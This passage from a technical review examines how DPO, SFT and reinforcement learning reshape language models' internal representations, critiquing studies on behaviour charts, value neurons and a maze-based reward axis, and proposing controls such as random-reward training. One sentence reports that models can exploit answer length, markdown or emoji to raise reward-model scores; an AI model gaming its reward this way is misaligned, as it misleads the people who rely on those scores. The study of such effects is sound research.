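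Wang and colleagues measured directly how much of the geometry behind a behaviour survives tuning. For each behaviour, they built a chart, which consists of the main directions of variation among a selected set of MLP units. To select the units, they averaged each unit's activity over the words in each example that show the behaviour, such as a repeated phrase or the passage in which an answer agrees with the user. They then trained a classifier to recognize the behaviour, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and kept the units with positive weights. Of the 458,752 MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B, this left 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy.

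The researchers tested whether the repetition charts affect behaviour by weakening or amplifying the part of the activations that lay within them. Moving from the weakest to the strongest setting raised the repetition rate in all 23 models, by 0.119 on average. The rate rose by only 0.033 in Llama-3.1-8B, partly because that model already repeated itself in about 90% of cases.

They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. For each behaviour, they trained one version to show more of it ("up") and one to show less ("down"). The overlap in the table measures how closely each tuned model's chart matches the base model's, where 1 means identical. The behaviour score for repetition is the rate of repeated three-character sequences, and the score for sycophancy is a preference for sycophantic answers.

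| Behaviour | Training | Overlap with base (up / down) | Behaviour score (up / down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.693 / 0.711 | 0.723 / 0.372 |
| Repetition | DPO | 0.960 / 0.920 | 0.403 / 0.434 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.942 / 0.565 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.773 / 0.804 | 0.646 / 0.330 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.938 / 0.939 | 0.474 / 0.436 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | 0.721 / 0.695 | 0.666 / 0.297 |

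In the runs that produced the mean overlaps given earlier (0.939 for DPO and 0.745 for SFT), the mean angles were 7.64 and 25.07 degrees, respectively. Wang and colleagues also traced four pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers word by word through the base model's chart. After DPO, the paths stayed mostly in the region the base model had used, while after SFT they moved elsewhere. The researchers conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, whereas "reward optimization", which in their experiments always means DPO, mainly changes how the model uses the geometry it already had.

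### DPO also changed behaviour less

DPO may have preserved the charts because it hardly changed the model. After SFT, the preference for sycophancy was 0.316 higher in the "up" model than in the "down" model, but after DPO the gap was only 0.038. The DPO model trained toward repetition repeated slightly less than the one trained against it.

The training settings help explain this. SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's and ran for 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. Both used AdamW with the same kind of learning-rate schedule, so by the same reasoning as for the comparison by Elcock and colleagues, SFT could have moved each weight 33 to 200 times as far. This comparison is too uneven to show that DPO preserves geometry better than SFT for the same change in behaviour.

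Some of the small movement after DPO may not come from training. After six steps, the two sycophancy runs had the same overlap with the base model, 0.9498, and the same probability of sycophancy, 0.3550, although they were training in opposite directions. The overlap had already fallen by 0.050, and it fell by only about 0.011 more over the remaining 54 steps. The initial drop probably comes from the measurement procedure, such as fitting a new classifier to each checkpoint. By the end, the probability of sycophancy was 0.370 in one run and 0.342 in the other, compared with 0.886 after SFT had trained the model to be sycophantic.

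The repetition scores have a different problem. The paper gives a formula that relates overlap $S$ to a distance $d$ between two charts with $r$ dimensions:

$$d=\sqrt{r(1-S)}.$$

For the two DPO runs, the reported distances are 1.00 and 1.41, so $r$ must be 25 in both cases. The overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 are then exactly 24/25 and 23/25. The mean angles of 3.6 and 7.2 degrees also match a case where all the directions are identical except for one at right angles in the first run and two in the second.

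This would happen if each chart kept as many directions as it had units. The overlap would measure only how many units both classifiers had selected, and wouldn't reflect any change in how those units vary together. Wang and colleagues describe keeping only enough directions to explain 90% of the variation, and report that nine are enough for repetition in the base model. But the published overlaps don't seem to come from nine-dimensional charts.

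The sycophancy charts don't have that problem, but their connection to sycophancy is uncertain. In the base model's activations, the direction with the most variation had a cosine of only 0.003 with the direction the classifier used to detect sycophancy. Much of the chart may therefore reflect other differences between the answers, such as their subject.

SFT may also have changed the geometry less than the overlaps suggest. Wang and colleagues compared how well the base model's chart and the tuned model's own chart separated examples with and without the behaviour after tuning. A ratio near 1 means the base model's chart separates them about as well as the tuned model's. After SFT the ratios were between 0.81 and 0.97, so the base model's chart remained useful even though the subspace had turned.

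Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO usually made modest changes to where the hidden states fell within the charts and how strongly they affected the output. We would expect a clear change in one or the other if DPO had reweighted the charts. The results support the claim that light DPO training leaves these charts largely unchanged, but they don't establish how DPO changes behaviour when it has a substantial effect.

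### DPO after SFT

Running DPO after SFT further reduced the overlap with the base model in all four cases, by between 0.05 and 0.11, rather than restoring the base model's chart. There was little reason to expect DPO to restore it, because the reference model was a frozen copy of the SFT model. DPO therefore penalized departures from the SFT model, and it also pushed the behaviour in the same direction as SFT had.

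These runs also suggest that DPO's effect isn't always small. With the same learning rate and number of steps as before, it raised the "up" model's repetition score from 0.723 to 0.942. The second stage might also have moved the chart a long way, but checking this would require measuring its overlap with the SFT model.

*GRRR* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the weights of models trained first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning (RL). SFT accounted for nearly all of the change, and the rotations from the two stages were nearly perpendicular, so RL did little to undo SFT. A return to the base model was unlikely in any case, because the RL update was too small to cancel the SFT update.

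### One vector for every prompt

Raina and colleagues base their claim that DPO adds a nearly constant vector partly on the form of its loss. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens with output vectors $e_w$ and $e_l$, and $h$ is the last hidden state. The difference between the tokens' log-probabilities is $h\cdot v$, where $v=e_w-e_l$, because the normalizing term is the same for both and cancels. If $c$ is the same difference in the reference model, the loss and its gradient are

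$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(h\cdot v-c)\big),\qquad \nabla_h L=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h\cdot v-c)\big)\,v.$$

Reducing the loss therefore means moving $h$ along $v$, in steps that shrink as the model comes to favour the preferred token.

The derivation doesn't extend directly to real answers. After the first token where two answers differ, each has its own context and hidden states, so the normalizing terms no longer cancel. For each later token of the preferred answer, the loss pushes the hidden state towards that token's output vector and away from the probability-weighted average of the output vectors under the current model. An answer of a hundred tokens can produce a hundred different directions, and whether they add up to one common shift has to be measured.

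Raina and colleagues trained on two sets of chat preferences and compared each prompt's final-layer shift with the average shift. The cosines were mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. At 0.94, about 88% of a shift's squared length lies along the average direction. When they stacked the shifts into a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so no other single direction mattered much. The remaining 12% or so could still be spread over more than a dozen directions and differ from prompt to prompt.

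Neither measurement shows that the shift was constant, because both depend on its direction and not on whether its length varies. Suppose DPO moves bad answers by 1 unit along some direction and good answers by 3 units along the same direction. Every cosine would be 1 and the second singular value would be 0, as with a constant shift. But good and bad answers would be 2 units further apart along that direction, which could make the geometry more reward-aligned. Centering would not remove this difference. Raina and colleagues write the shift as $\alpha(x)\,v^*$, where the length $\alpha(x)$ can depend on the prompt $x$.

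Adding more of the vector to the base model's final hidden states improved ratings of the model's answers and reduced toxicity up to a point, after which the answers followed the prompts less closely. Subtracting more and more of the average shift from the tuned model's hidden states steadily undid the effects of DPO.

The two tests are less informative than they look. In the addition test, Raina and colleagues add the difference between the output vectors of a preferred and a rejected token to the final hidden state, which by construction raises the preferred token's score relative to the rejected one's. The subtraction test is better because it uses the measured average shift. But if nearly all of each prompt's shift lies along the average, subtracting the average leaves a hidden state close to the base model's, so the output should also be close to the base model's. The result therefore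 confirms only that the leftover part of the shift has little effect on the output.

Their evidence from other layers is harder to interpret. From about layer 22 up, the tuned model's hidden states varied along fewer directions than the base model's, but Li and colleagues found that DPO increased the number of directions in use. Centering might explain the disagreement. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state makes one direction dominate the spectrum of uncentered data, even though the distances between the states stay the same.

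### A large change in the final layers

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a CKA score for DPO much lower than the 1 that a constant shift would produce. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several losses on the same set of mathematics solutions. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights frozen, and trained only small additions to the attention weights.

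Three of the losses differed only in whether they weighted all solutions equally, dropped the wrong ones, or weighted solutions by reward. Their weight updates were almost the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. DPO's update was much smaller but spread over more directions, and its main directions were between 74 and 89 degrees from those of SFT. In the late layers, CKA for DPO fell to about 0.45, whereas most of the other methods left it close to 1.

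A CKA of 0.45 indicates a large change. In the earlier example with a topic axis and a weaker quality axis, reaching that score would require stretching the quality axis by a factor of about 14. Good and bad answers on the same topic would then be further apart than equally good answers on different topics. We can't infer from this score that DPO did anything like this, since amplifying any other weak direction would have the same effect. But a constant shift across all inputs can't be the whole explanation.

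The score of 0.45 appears to be measured against the starting model. If it were measured against the SFT model instead, it would show that DPO and SFT led to different geometries, and some of the distance could be due to SFT.

The DPO model kept its ability to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Its 93.5% accuracy on the GSM8K problem set was the highest of the methods, while SFT and its close relatives scored below the starting model. A large change in geometry therefore doesn't imply that a model has lost its earlier abilities.

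### What might reconcile the results?

The studies of DPO geometry trained different models on different data, and they also measured different things.

| | Wang and colleagues | Raina and colleagues | *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Training data | Repetitive or sycophantic answers and their alternatives | Chat preferences | Mathematics solutions |
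| What they measured | Selected MLP units from many layers | Mainly final-layer hidden states | Whole hidden states, layer by layer |
| Main result for DPO | High overlap with the base chart | Nearly parallel shifts | Low CKA in the late layers |

The charts could easily be consistent with the low CKA because the two differ in scope. A chart contains fewer than a hundred units chosen for one behaviour, so it could stay the same while the rest of the final layers changed. Changes concentrated near the output would also fit findings from other kinds of fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with their fine-tuned versions using CKA and found the largest changes in the later layers for every model and task.

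The choice of inputs might reconcile the parallel shifts with the low CKA. The choice of layer can't, because both results concern the end of the network. Raina and colleagues took one hidden state per prompt, from prompts of a similar kind. Suppose DPO adds the same vector whenever the model is about to begin an answer, but adds nothing in the middle of a calculation. The shifts would look constant across a set of prompts, but in a set that mixed both kinds of position, the vector would push the two groups apart, and CKA would fall if the vector was long enough. One could test this by calculating CKA separately for each kind of position.

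The strength of the training also varied. Raina and colleagues used $\beta=1$, while Wang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for DPO on the base model. The DPO loss on a pair falls to 0.01 once tuning has raised the preferred answer's log-probability, relative to the rejected one's, by about $4.6/\beta$, which is 4.6 at $\beta=1$ and 46 at $\beta=0.1$. A model trained to convergence with the smaller $\beta$ would therefore need to change its outputs much more, but the runs by Wang and colleagues were too short and gentle for the difference in $\beta$ to matter much.

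In the comparison on mathematics solutions, DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other losses. Changing the learning rate by that factor changed the direction of the weight update as well as its size, so some of the difference between DPO and SFT may come from the learning rate. It is still surprising that the smallest update went with the lowest CKA. A few coordinates with extreme values might be responsible, and recalculating CKA without them would be a simple check.

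### The missing evidence on PPO

All the preference-tuned models in these experiments were trained with DPO. Lee and colleagues present theirs as a case study of RLHF algorithms, and Wang and colleagues extend their conclusion to reward optimization in general, but neither group tested PPO. Direct measurements of geometry before and after PPO-based RLHF are rare. The nearest result so far is from Chan and colleagues, who calculated a unit-matching score for a Qwen model trained with PPO on chat data. The score was high on exam questions but much lower on mathematical reasoning. This result covers only one model and one measure, and rotation alone can lower the score.

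PPO may not behave like DPO, because a model trained with PPO learns from its own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. The comparison on mathematics solutions suggests that this difference can matter a lot. GRPO's weight update had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with SFT's when it used the fixed solutions, but was almost entirely perpendicular to SFT's when the model wrote its own. The second result is only a rough estimate because it comes from one learning rate and one random seed.

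For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same SFT model on the same human preferences, one with DPO and the other with PPO and a reward model fitted to those preferences. They would then compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The measurement would take little compute. Runwal and colleagues used only 200 prompts of each type for their CKA comparisons of RLVR and averaged the hidden states over tokens.

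## Does the geometry come to follow the reward?

Several studies have found that a tuned model's hidden states contain information about reward, such as whether an answer is right or how highly a reward model would score it. Most of this evidence comes from models after training, so it can't show that reward training put the information there. The clearest comparison with untrained models is a 2026 study that used a maze with arbitrary rewards. Its results suggest that training linked the maze's outcomes to a direction that already affected how the models behaved.

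### An early attempt with sentiment

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues asked whether a tuned model's activations reflect the feedback it received. For one task, they used PPO to train small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words whose sentiment people had rated from −4 to +4. The researchers added up the ratings in a text, divided by 5 and capped the result at ±10.

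They then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured the distance from the neutral word's activations to those of the positive and negative words, and trained a probe to predict it. Because a distance has no sign, the researchers made the distances for negative words negative, so part of what the probe learned to predict came from their labels rather than from the model.

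Marks and colleagues defined a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations caused by training, but they trained their probes on the tuned model's activations. A pretrained model plausibly distinguishes "great" from "awful" already, because the difference helps it predict the rest of a review, and a probe could succeed by detecting that existing distinction alone.

### Do similar answers earn similar rewards?

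Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared the similarity of hidden states directly with reward. They compared samples in pairs, where each sample was a prompt and an answer with a preference label. In the deeper layers, samples with the same label had more similar hidden states than samples with different labels, and the gap widened with depth. Samples with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer reward-model scores, and this correlation was strong.

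A reward-aligned geometry would produce this pattern, but so would one that groups answers by length or formatting, if the reward model prefers certain lengths or formats. Huang and colleagues list length, markdown formatting and emoji among the features that a language model can exploit to raise its reward. In their experiments, GRPO lengthened answers by 36% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and by 17% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The two plots don't separate reward from length, and neither includes an earlier version of the tuned model for comparison.

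The researchers aimed to improve the reward model by giving it the language model's hidden states as an extra input. After training, the combined reward model predicted preferences with 77.4% accuracy for the Qwen model, up from 72.3% for the ordinary reward model. The Llama model won 34.5% of length-adjusted comparisons when trained against the combined reward model, and 25.4% when trained against a version that received random noise instead of the hidden states.

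The hidden states evidently helped, but noise is a weak control because it contains no information about the answer. A stricter control would use hidden states from a copy of the language model frozen before reinforcement learning. If those helped just as much, the useful information was already present before that training.

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of similarity to unfinished answers. Its Hista method estimates how likely a partial answer is to succeed by averaging the final rewards of other attempts, with more weight on attempts whose hidden states are close to its own. In every subject tested, Hista's estimates were more accurate than the plain group average that GRPO uses. Partial answers with nearby hidden states therefore tend to have similar chances of success. This could be true of the base model too, since two attempts that have made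 the same mistake contain similar text.

Chen and colleagues also tested PPO's critic by freezing the language model and training the critic on finished attempts. On unseen problems, the critic's average error was 0.161, almost the same as the 0.164 error from using the group average as the estimate, and its estimates clustered around that average. So even a network trained to predict value learned little more than how hard each problem was. Problem difficulty is therefore an obvious alternative explanation when hidden states appear to encode value.

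### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the coordinates that carry such information. They call each coordinate of a hidden state a neuron, so the word here doesn't refer to the MLP units discussed earlier. The value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will go on to get it right.

The researchers trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict this value from one layer's hidden states. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction to agree with the next one and the last prediction to agree with the actual reward. They then removed hidden-state coordinates from the probe's input, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe's accuracy hardly fell when it used less than 1% of the coordinates, and they call the ones that were kept value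 neurons.

The probe's accuracy was moderate to begin with. Xu and colleagues took its prediction at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and measured how often it ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong. Chance is 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, while question length alone averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons because the researchers report the neurons' score at the best pruning level.

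By the end of the answer, the score was mostly above 0.8. By then the model has written its reasoning, and the probe may be detecting signs of trouble in the text, such as false starts.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on competition mathematics. Without this ablation, accuracy was 75.2%.

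| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons from a probe for next-token prediction | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons chosen by a standard pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

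These neurons clearly matter, but perhaps not because they encode reward. Zeroing the few coordinates with extreme values could damage a model whatever those coordinates represent, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with them. The comparison with next-token neurons is some evidence against this explanation, because the researchers selected both sets of neurons in the same way and the sets barely overlapped.

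Answer length could also explain the contrast between reasoning and recall. Suppose the damage causes a fatal error at 0.3% of tokens. A 300-token solution would then avoid such an error 41% of the time, and a five-token factual answer nearly 99% of the time. A more specific test would raise or lower the value neurons' activity instead of erasing it, and check whether the model became more or less confident.

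Xu and colleagues also found what they call dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. These neurons track prediction error, which is the change in the model's chance of success. If a paragraph of reasoning raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is +0.5. The researchers estimated these chances by sampling many completions from the end of each paragraph. A small share of neurons was again enough for a probe to predict the error. They kept only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction, so the result covers only clear breakthroughs and mistakes. When they used the probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph break, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

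Value neurons identified on one dataset overlapped with those identified on others more than chance would predict, as did the value neurons of two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B in different RLVR runs. Separate runs would be unlikely to settle on the same coordinates unless something in the shared base model favoured them, so the overlap between the models hints that they inherited the value code from it. But the overlap could also arise because both models share coordinates with unusually large activations. And because both had been through RLVR, comparing them can't show whether the code existed before that training.

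This kind of code may hardly affect the geometry, like a value gradient stored in a low-variance direction. If the code uses 1% of the coordinates and these have average variance, they contribute about 1% of the squared distance between two hidden states.

### Where correct attempts converge

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, sampled several solutions to each problem from RL-trained Qwen3 models, kept the correct ones, and measured the cosine similarity between their hidden states at each position. In the last layer, the similarity was about 0.4 during the reasoning, when the solutions were taking different routes. It reached about 0.84 at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer, and rose above 0.9 within the answer. In earlier layers, the similarity changed much less with position.

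A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees, so the attempts were close but hadn't fully converged. The researchers added a term to the training loss to bring them closer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAPO}}+0.001\,(1-\bar c).$$

DAPO is a variant of GRPO. $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between the last-layer hidden states of correct attempts at the same problem, taken just before the answer marker. The gradient of this term is always perpendicular to the hidden state it acts on, so it turns that state towards the others without directly changing its length.

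Average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 41.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 52.0% to 58.2% for one with 4 billion, and from 60.3% to 65.7% for one with 14 billion. The models also became more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts. The researchers suggest that the extra term trains a model to represent its decision the same way however it reached that decision.

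Wang, Yuan and colleagues report that correct attempts at a problem are closer to one another than to wrong ones. This may reflect the answer rather than the reward, because the last hidden state has to lead to the text that comes next, and that text is the same for all correct attempts and different for wrong ones. Comparing wrong attempts that reach the same wrong answer would be more informative, because if they converge just as tightly, the geometry is following the answer.

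The extra term also compares only attempts at the same problem, so it never pulls the hidden states for a right answer about triangles towards those for a right answer about prime numbers, which a shared reward axis would require. Like the loss that Leeftink and colleagues applied to recurrent networks, it shows that training can shape hidden states effectively when the objective includes them. There is no figure from before training to compare with the similarity of 0.84 in models trained without the extra term.

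### A maze with arbitrary rewards

In mathematics and conversation tasks, reward is hard to separate from correctness, length and difficulty. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* by inventing a task in which the reward was arbitrary. Language models moved through a maze of emoji by choosing one of four directions. A ruler (called Gold) brought a reward, a rolodex (Mold) brought a punishment and a receipt (Path) was neutral. The researchers picked these emoji because they have few emotional associations.

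After training, they averaged the activations for moves ending on each kind of tile. Call these averages $g$, $m$ and $p$. The reward and punishment vectors compare each outcome with the other two:

$$v_{\text{Gold}}=g-\frac{m+p}{2},\qquad v_{\text{Mold}}=m-\frac{g+p}{2}.$$

The two vectors were nearly antiparallel, meaning that they pointed in almost opposite directions. Some of this follows from how they are defined, because the cosine between them would already be −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart, with no scale from bad to good. A stricter test subtracts only the neutral average, giving $g-p$ and $m-p$. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5. In the discussion beneath *How's it going*, a summary of the study, its author reports that these vectors are also antiparallel. The neutral outcome lies between the other two, though the three form more of a triangle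 than a straight line.

The vectors also had effects unrelated to mazes. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely, and the punishment vector favoured words for failure and impossibility. It also aligned with the model's representations of negative emotions. Adding the punishment vector to the activations made models describe their own state more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and backtrack excessively while reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

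Without any steering, a model's activations on mathematics and exam questions lay further towards the Gold end of this axis when its answer was right and further towards the Mold end when it was wrong. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so confidence can't fully explain the difference.

Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis. They use "functional welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going relative to a system's goals, judging by its behaviour, and they do not claim that the models experience anything. Their interpretation is debatable. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a later response, describes the maze as mostly, but not entirely, neutral and argues that a single measure, such as position on this axis, is unlikely to be enough.

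The reward vector might simply have picked up any pleasant associations the ruler emoji had. In the most important control, the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, trained again and got the same effects. The vectors therefore depended on which tile the training favoured, not on what the emoji looked like or meant.

### Why the axis was probably there already

Han and colleagues added the vectors from maze-trained models to copies that had not been trained on the maze. Sentiment, backtracking, confidence and refusal changed in the same ways. The effects appeared even in a model that had only been pretrained, so they can't come from earlier tuning with human preferences.

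A vector affects behaviour only through the layers that come after it. If maze training had created a new direction, we would not expect the later layers of an untrained model to respond to it with such a coherent set of changes. The vector might have had no effect or produced nonsense. The untrained model must therefore already have used at least part of the direction, and the simpler explanation is that training made use of an existing axis rather than creating one.

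Training still changed how the model represented the maze. Vectors extracted in the same way from the untrained model had little relation to emotion. The trained model's axis distinguished Gold from Mold moves in the trained model but not in the untrained one. So training seems to have positioned the maze's outcomes along an axis that already existed.

This is the best available evidence that tuning can move representations towards reward. It is weaker than a full test of geometry because Han and colleagues defined the axis as the difference between Gold and Mold in the trained model, so it was bound to separate them in that model. The untrained model may also have separated the two outcomes along another direction, such as one for the emoji themselves. If so, training changed the direction of the separation but may not have increased the distance.

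Steering also can't show that the whole reward vector was inherited. If the vector has a cosine of 0.5 with an existing axis, only a quarter of its squared length lies along that axis, and the other three-quarters could be new. Adding the vector to an untrained model would still produce the familiar effects, because the model would respond to the quarter it already used. *How's it going* acknowledges that functional welfare may be only one part of what the reward vector represents.

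The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitates good moves also learns which tiles to reach and which to avoid, without receiving a reward. The geometry may therefore follow the goal of the task, however the model learned it. If so, finding that tuned models organize their representations around reward wouldn't by itself show an effect specific to reinforcement learning.

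It is also unclear whether the axis measures amounts of reward or only distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A reader asked whether the vectors tracked the total reward of a whole path through the maze. The author replied that this was still unknown, but expected the vectors to separate high-reward paths from low-reward ones.

Evidence from trained steering vectors also favours inheritance from the base model, though it concerns skills more than reward. Because these vectors can match full reinforcement learning, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* suggests that the base models already had the knowledge they needed.

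However, a direction learned from reward need not represent reward. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained with reinforcement learning in the last layer worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Opening with "To" may lead the model into a more careful solution, but the vector applies the same push to every answer, so it can increase reward without separating good answers from bad.

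### What else could look like reward?

In RLVR, a representation that encodes correctness also encodes reward as long as the checker works perfectly. Correctness and reward differ when the checker also requires a particular format, because a correct but badly formatted answer then earns nothing. The hidden state for such an answer should lie near those of other correct answers if the model's geometry follows correctness, and near those of wrong answers if it follows reward. Such answers are easy to produce by removing the required wrapper from correct solutions, though one would have to take the hidden state from the same kind of position each time.

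Fluency is a likely confound in preference tuning. Raters and reward models may rate fluent text higher, and a base model also gives it a higher probability. The base model's hidden states might therefore separate preferred from rejected answers even before tuning. A researcher could measure fluency as the average log-probability of each answer's tokens under the base model and include differences in it as another term in the regression.

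Sentiment is harder to control for, because the maze results suggest that reward and sentiment share an axis inside the model. Swapping the emoji removed sentiment from the task but not from the model's representation. In ordinary text, an apology or an admission of error might move the representation towards the Mold end of that axis, whatever reward the answer later receives. Wrong solutions are more likely than right ones to contain such phrases, so a study of mathematics would need some wrong solutions written with complete confidence and some right ones that contain a false start.

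Even when a probe decodes reward itself, the model may not use that information. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates and encode many facts about a text that don't affect what the model writes next. Ablation and steering are better tests of whether the model uses the information. The steering results from the maze are easier to interpret than ablation results, because pushing in opposite directions along the axis had opposite effects, whereas zeroing neurons can only damage a model or leave it unchanged.

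Probes are also insensitive to some changes in geometry. In the earlier example with four answers, a linear probe separates good from bad with 100% accuracy both before and after tuning triples the quality axis, although the reward coefficient rises from 4 to 36. A probe can also become more accurate while good and bad answers stay the same distance apart on average, if tuning removes noise along the reward direction.

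### The missing regression

None of the studies above regressed distances on reward, topic, length and style for the same answers before and after tuning. Huang and colleagues came closest by relating similarity to differences in reward, but they did not account for topic, length or style, and they did not analyze the model before tuning.

The method could build on earlier work that tracked other variables through training in a similar way. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) built tables of the distances that various linguistic features predict and compared them with the distances between a model's word representations as training went on. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared models with brain recordings, using four checkpoints from each model's training. For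 each of the three stages between checkpoints, it calculated how far the hidden state for every input had moved and built a table of the differences between these movements. It then used all three tables to predict distances between brain responses.

A table of the differences between answers' movements would suit the reward question well. When tuning triples the quality axis in the four-answer example, every good answer moves by (0, 2) and every bad one by (0, −2). The movements of two answers of equal quality differ by 0, whatever their topics, and those of a good and a bad answer differ by 4. These differences match the differences in reward exactly, without any correction for topic. If tuning moved every answer by the same vector, every entry in the table would be 0.

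Rotation would distort this comparison. Turning the whole example by 10 degrees makes the movements of answers on different topics differ by about 3.5 units, even though the distances between answers stay the same. Researchers would first have to rotate the tuned model's representations to align with the base model's. They would also still need the terms for length and style, because tuning may have amplified length or style instead.

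### Training on random rewards

Even if the reward coefficient rose, the reward might not be the cause. RLVR reinforces thousands of the model's own answers, which could increase its confidence in whatever it already tended to write. High-confidence answers are more often correct, so the added confidence could separate the model's representations of correct and incorrect answers even without the checker's signal.

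Random-reward training would test this. Researchers would train a second copy of the base model with the same prompts, algorithm and settings, but give each answer a reward by tossing a coin. Let $A$ be an answer's normalized reward in GRPO. If the rewards are random, $A$ is unrelated to the answer $y$ and averages zero, so for the first update

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

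Rewards assigned by coin toss do not push the model in any particular direction on average. Each update is still nonzero, because a finite group of coin tosses never balances out perfectly for every token, and these updates accumulate. Other parts of the algorithm, such as the limit on how much an answer's probability may change in one update, can also turn random updates into a systematic drift. The model therefore changes even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are good.

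The researchers would then fit the regression to all three models using the real rewards. Suppose the reward coefficient is 4 in the base model, 12 after training on random rewards and 36 after training on real ones. Training on real rewards raised the coefficient by 32, but training on random rewards also raised it by 8. The difference of 24 is a better estimate of what the reward contributed.

The random reward has to be drawn again each time the model gives an answer. If a given answer always received the same random reward, a model could memorize which answers to repeat, and its geometry might come to follow those arbitrary labels. Several runs would also be necessary, because each series of random rewards changes the model differently. As in the comparisons with SFT, the checkpoints should be matched on KL divergence.

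Swapping the rewards, as Han and colleagues did with the emoji, is a different test from the regression, which uses squared differences in reward. Those differences stay the same if every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1, so a model trained to give wrong answers could show the same rise in the reward coefficient as one trained to give right answers. Distances can show that good and bad answers have moved apart, but a direction, such as the reward vector, is needed to show which of them the training favoured.

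Random rewards also complement the comparison with SFT, since each removes a different ingredient.

| Training | The model learns from its own answers | Training shows which answers are good | It uses rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR with real rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLVR with random rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| SFT on the model's own right answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| SFT on another model's right answers | No | Yes | No |

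The SFT result from the maze suggests that the coefficient would rise with any training that shows the model which answers are good, and would stay nearly level with random rewards. If only real rewards raised the coefficient, the effect on geometry would be specific to reinforcement learning.

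## Is the change confined to a few layers and directions?

Researchers can often reproduce most of what reinforcement learning does to a model's behaviour by adding one vector at one layer. A small, local change can therefore be enough, but ordinary training may still change the model elsewhere. Training usually changes hidden states most near the output, while single vectors work best in the lower and middle layers. Many different layers and directions can also produce a similar improvement.

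### Few layers, few directions or few units

A change can be confined to a few layers, to a few directions within a layer, or to a few units within a layer, and none of these implies the other two. Suppose tuning moves the hidden states at one layer along a direction that weights all 4,096 units equally. The change is confined to one layer and one direction, but every unit changes, each by 1/64 of the distance moved. If tuning instead doubles the activity of the same three units in every layer, the change involves few units but every layer.

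The number of units that change also depends on the coordinate system. If one unit changes and we then rotate the layer's hidden states, the change may spread over thousands of units, though it still lies along one direction.

The nearly parallel shifts after DPO are evidence about directions at the final layer, and the value neurons are evidence about units. Neither shows how many layers training changed.

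### How activation patching works

Comparing hidden states before and after tuning shows where they differ, but some differences may have no effect on behaviour. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying activations from one model, or one run, into another. To test a layer's role in preference tuning, a researcher would do the following:

1. Give the base model a prompt with a preferred answer and the same prompt with a rejected answer. The margin is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.
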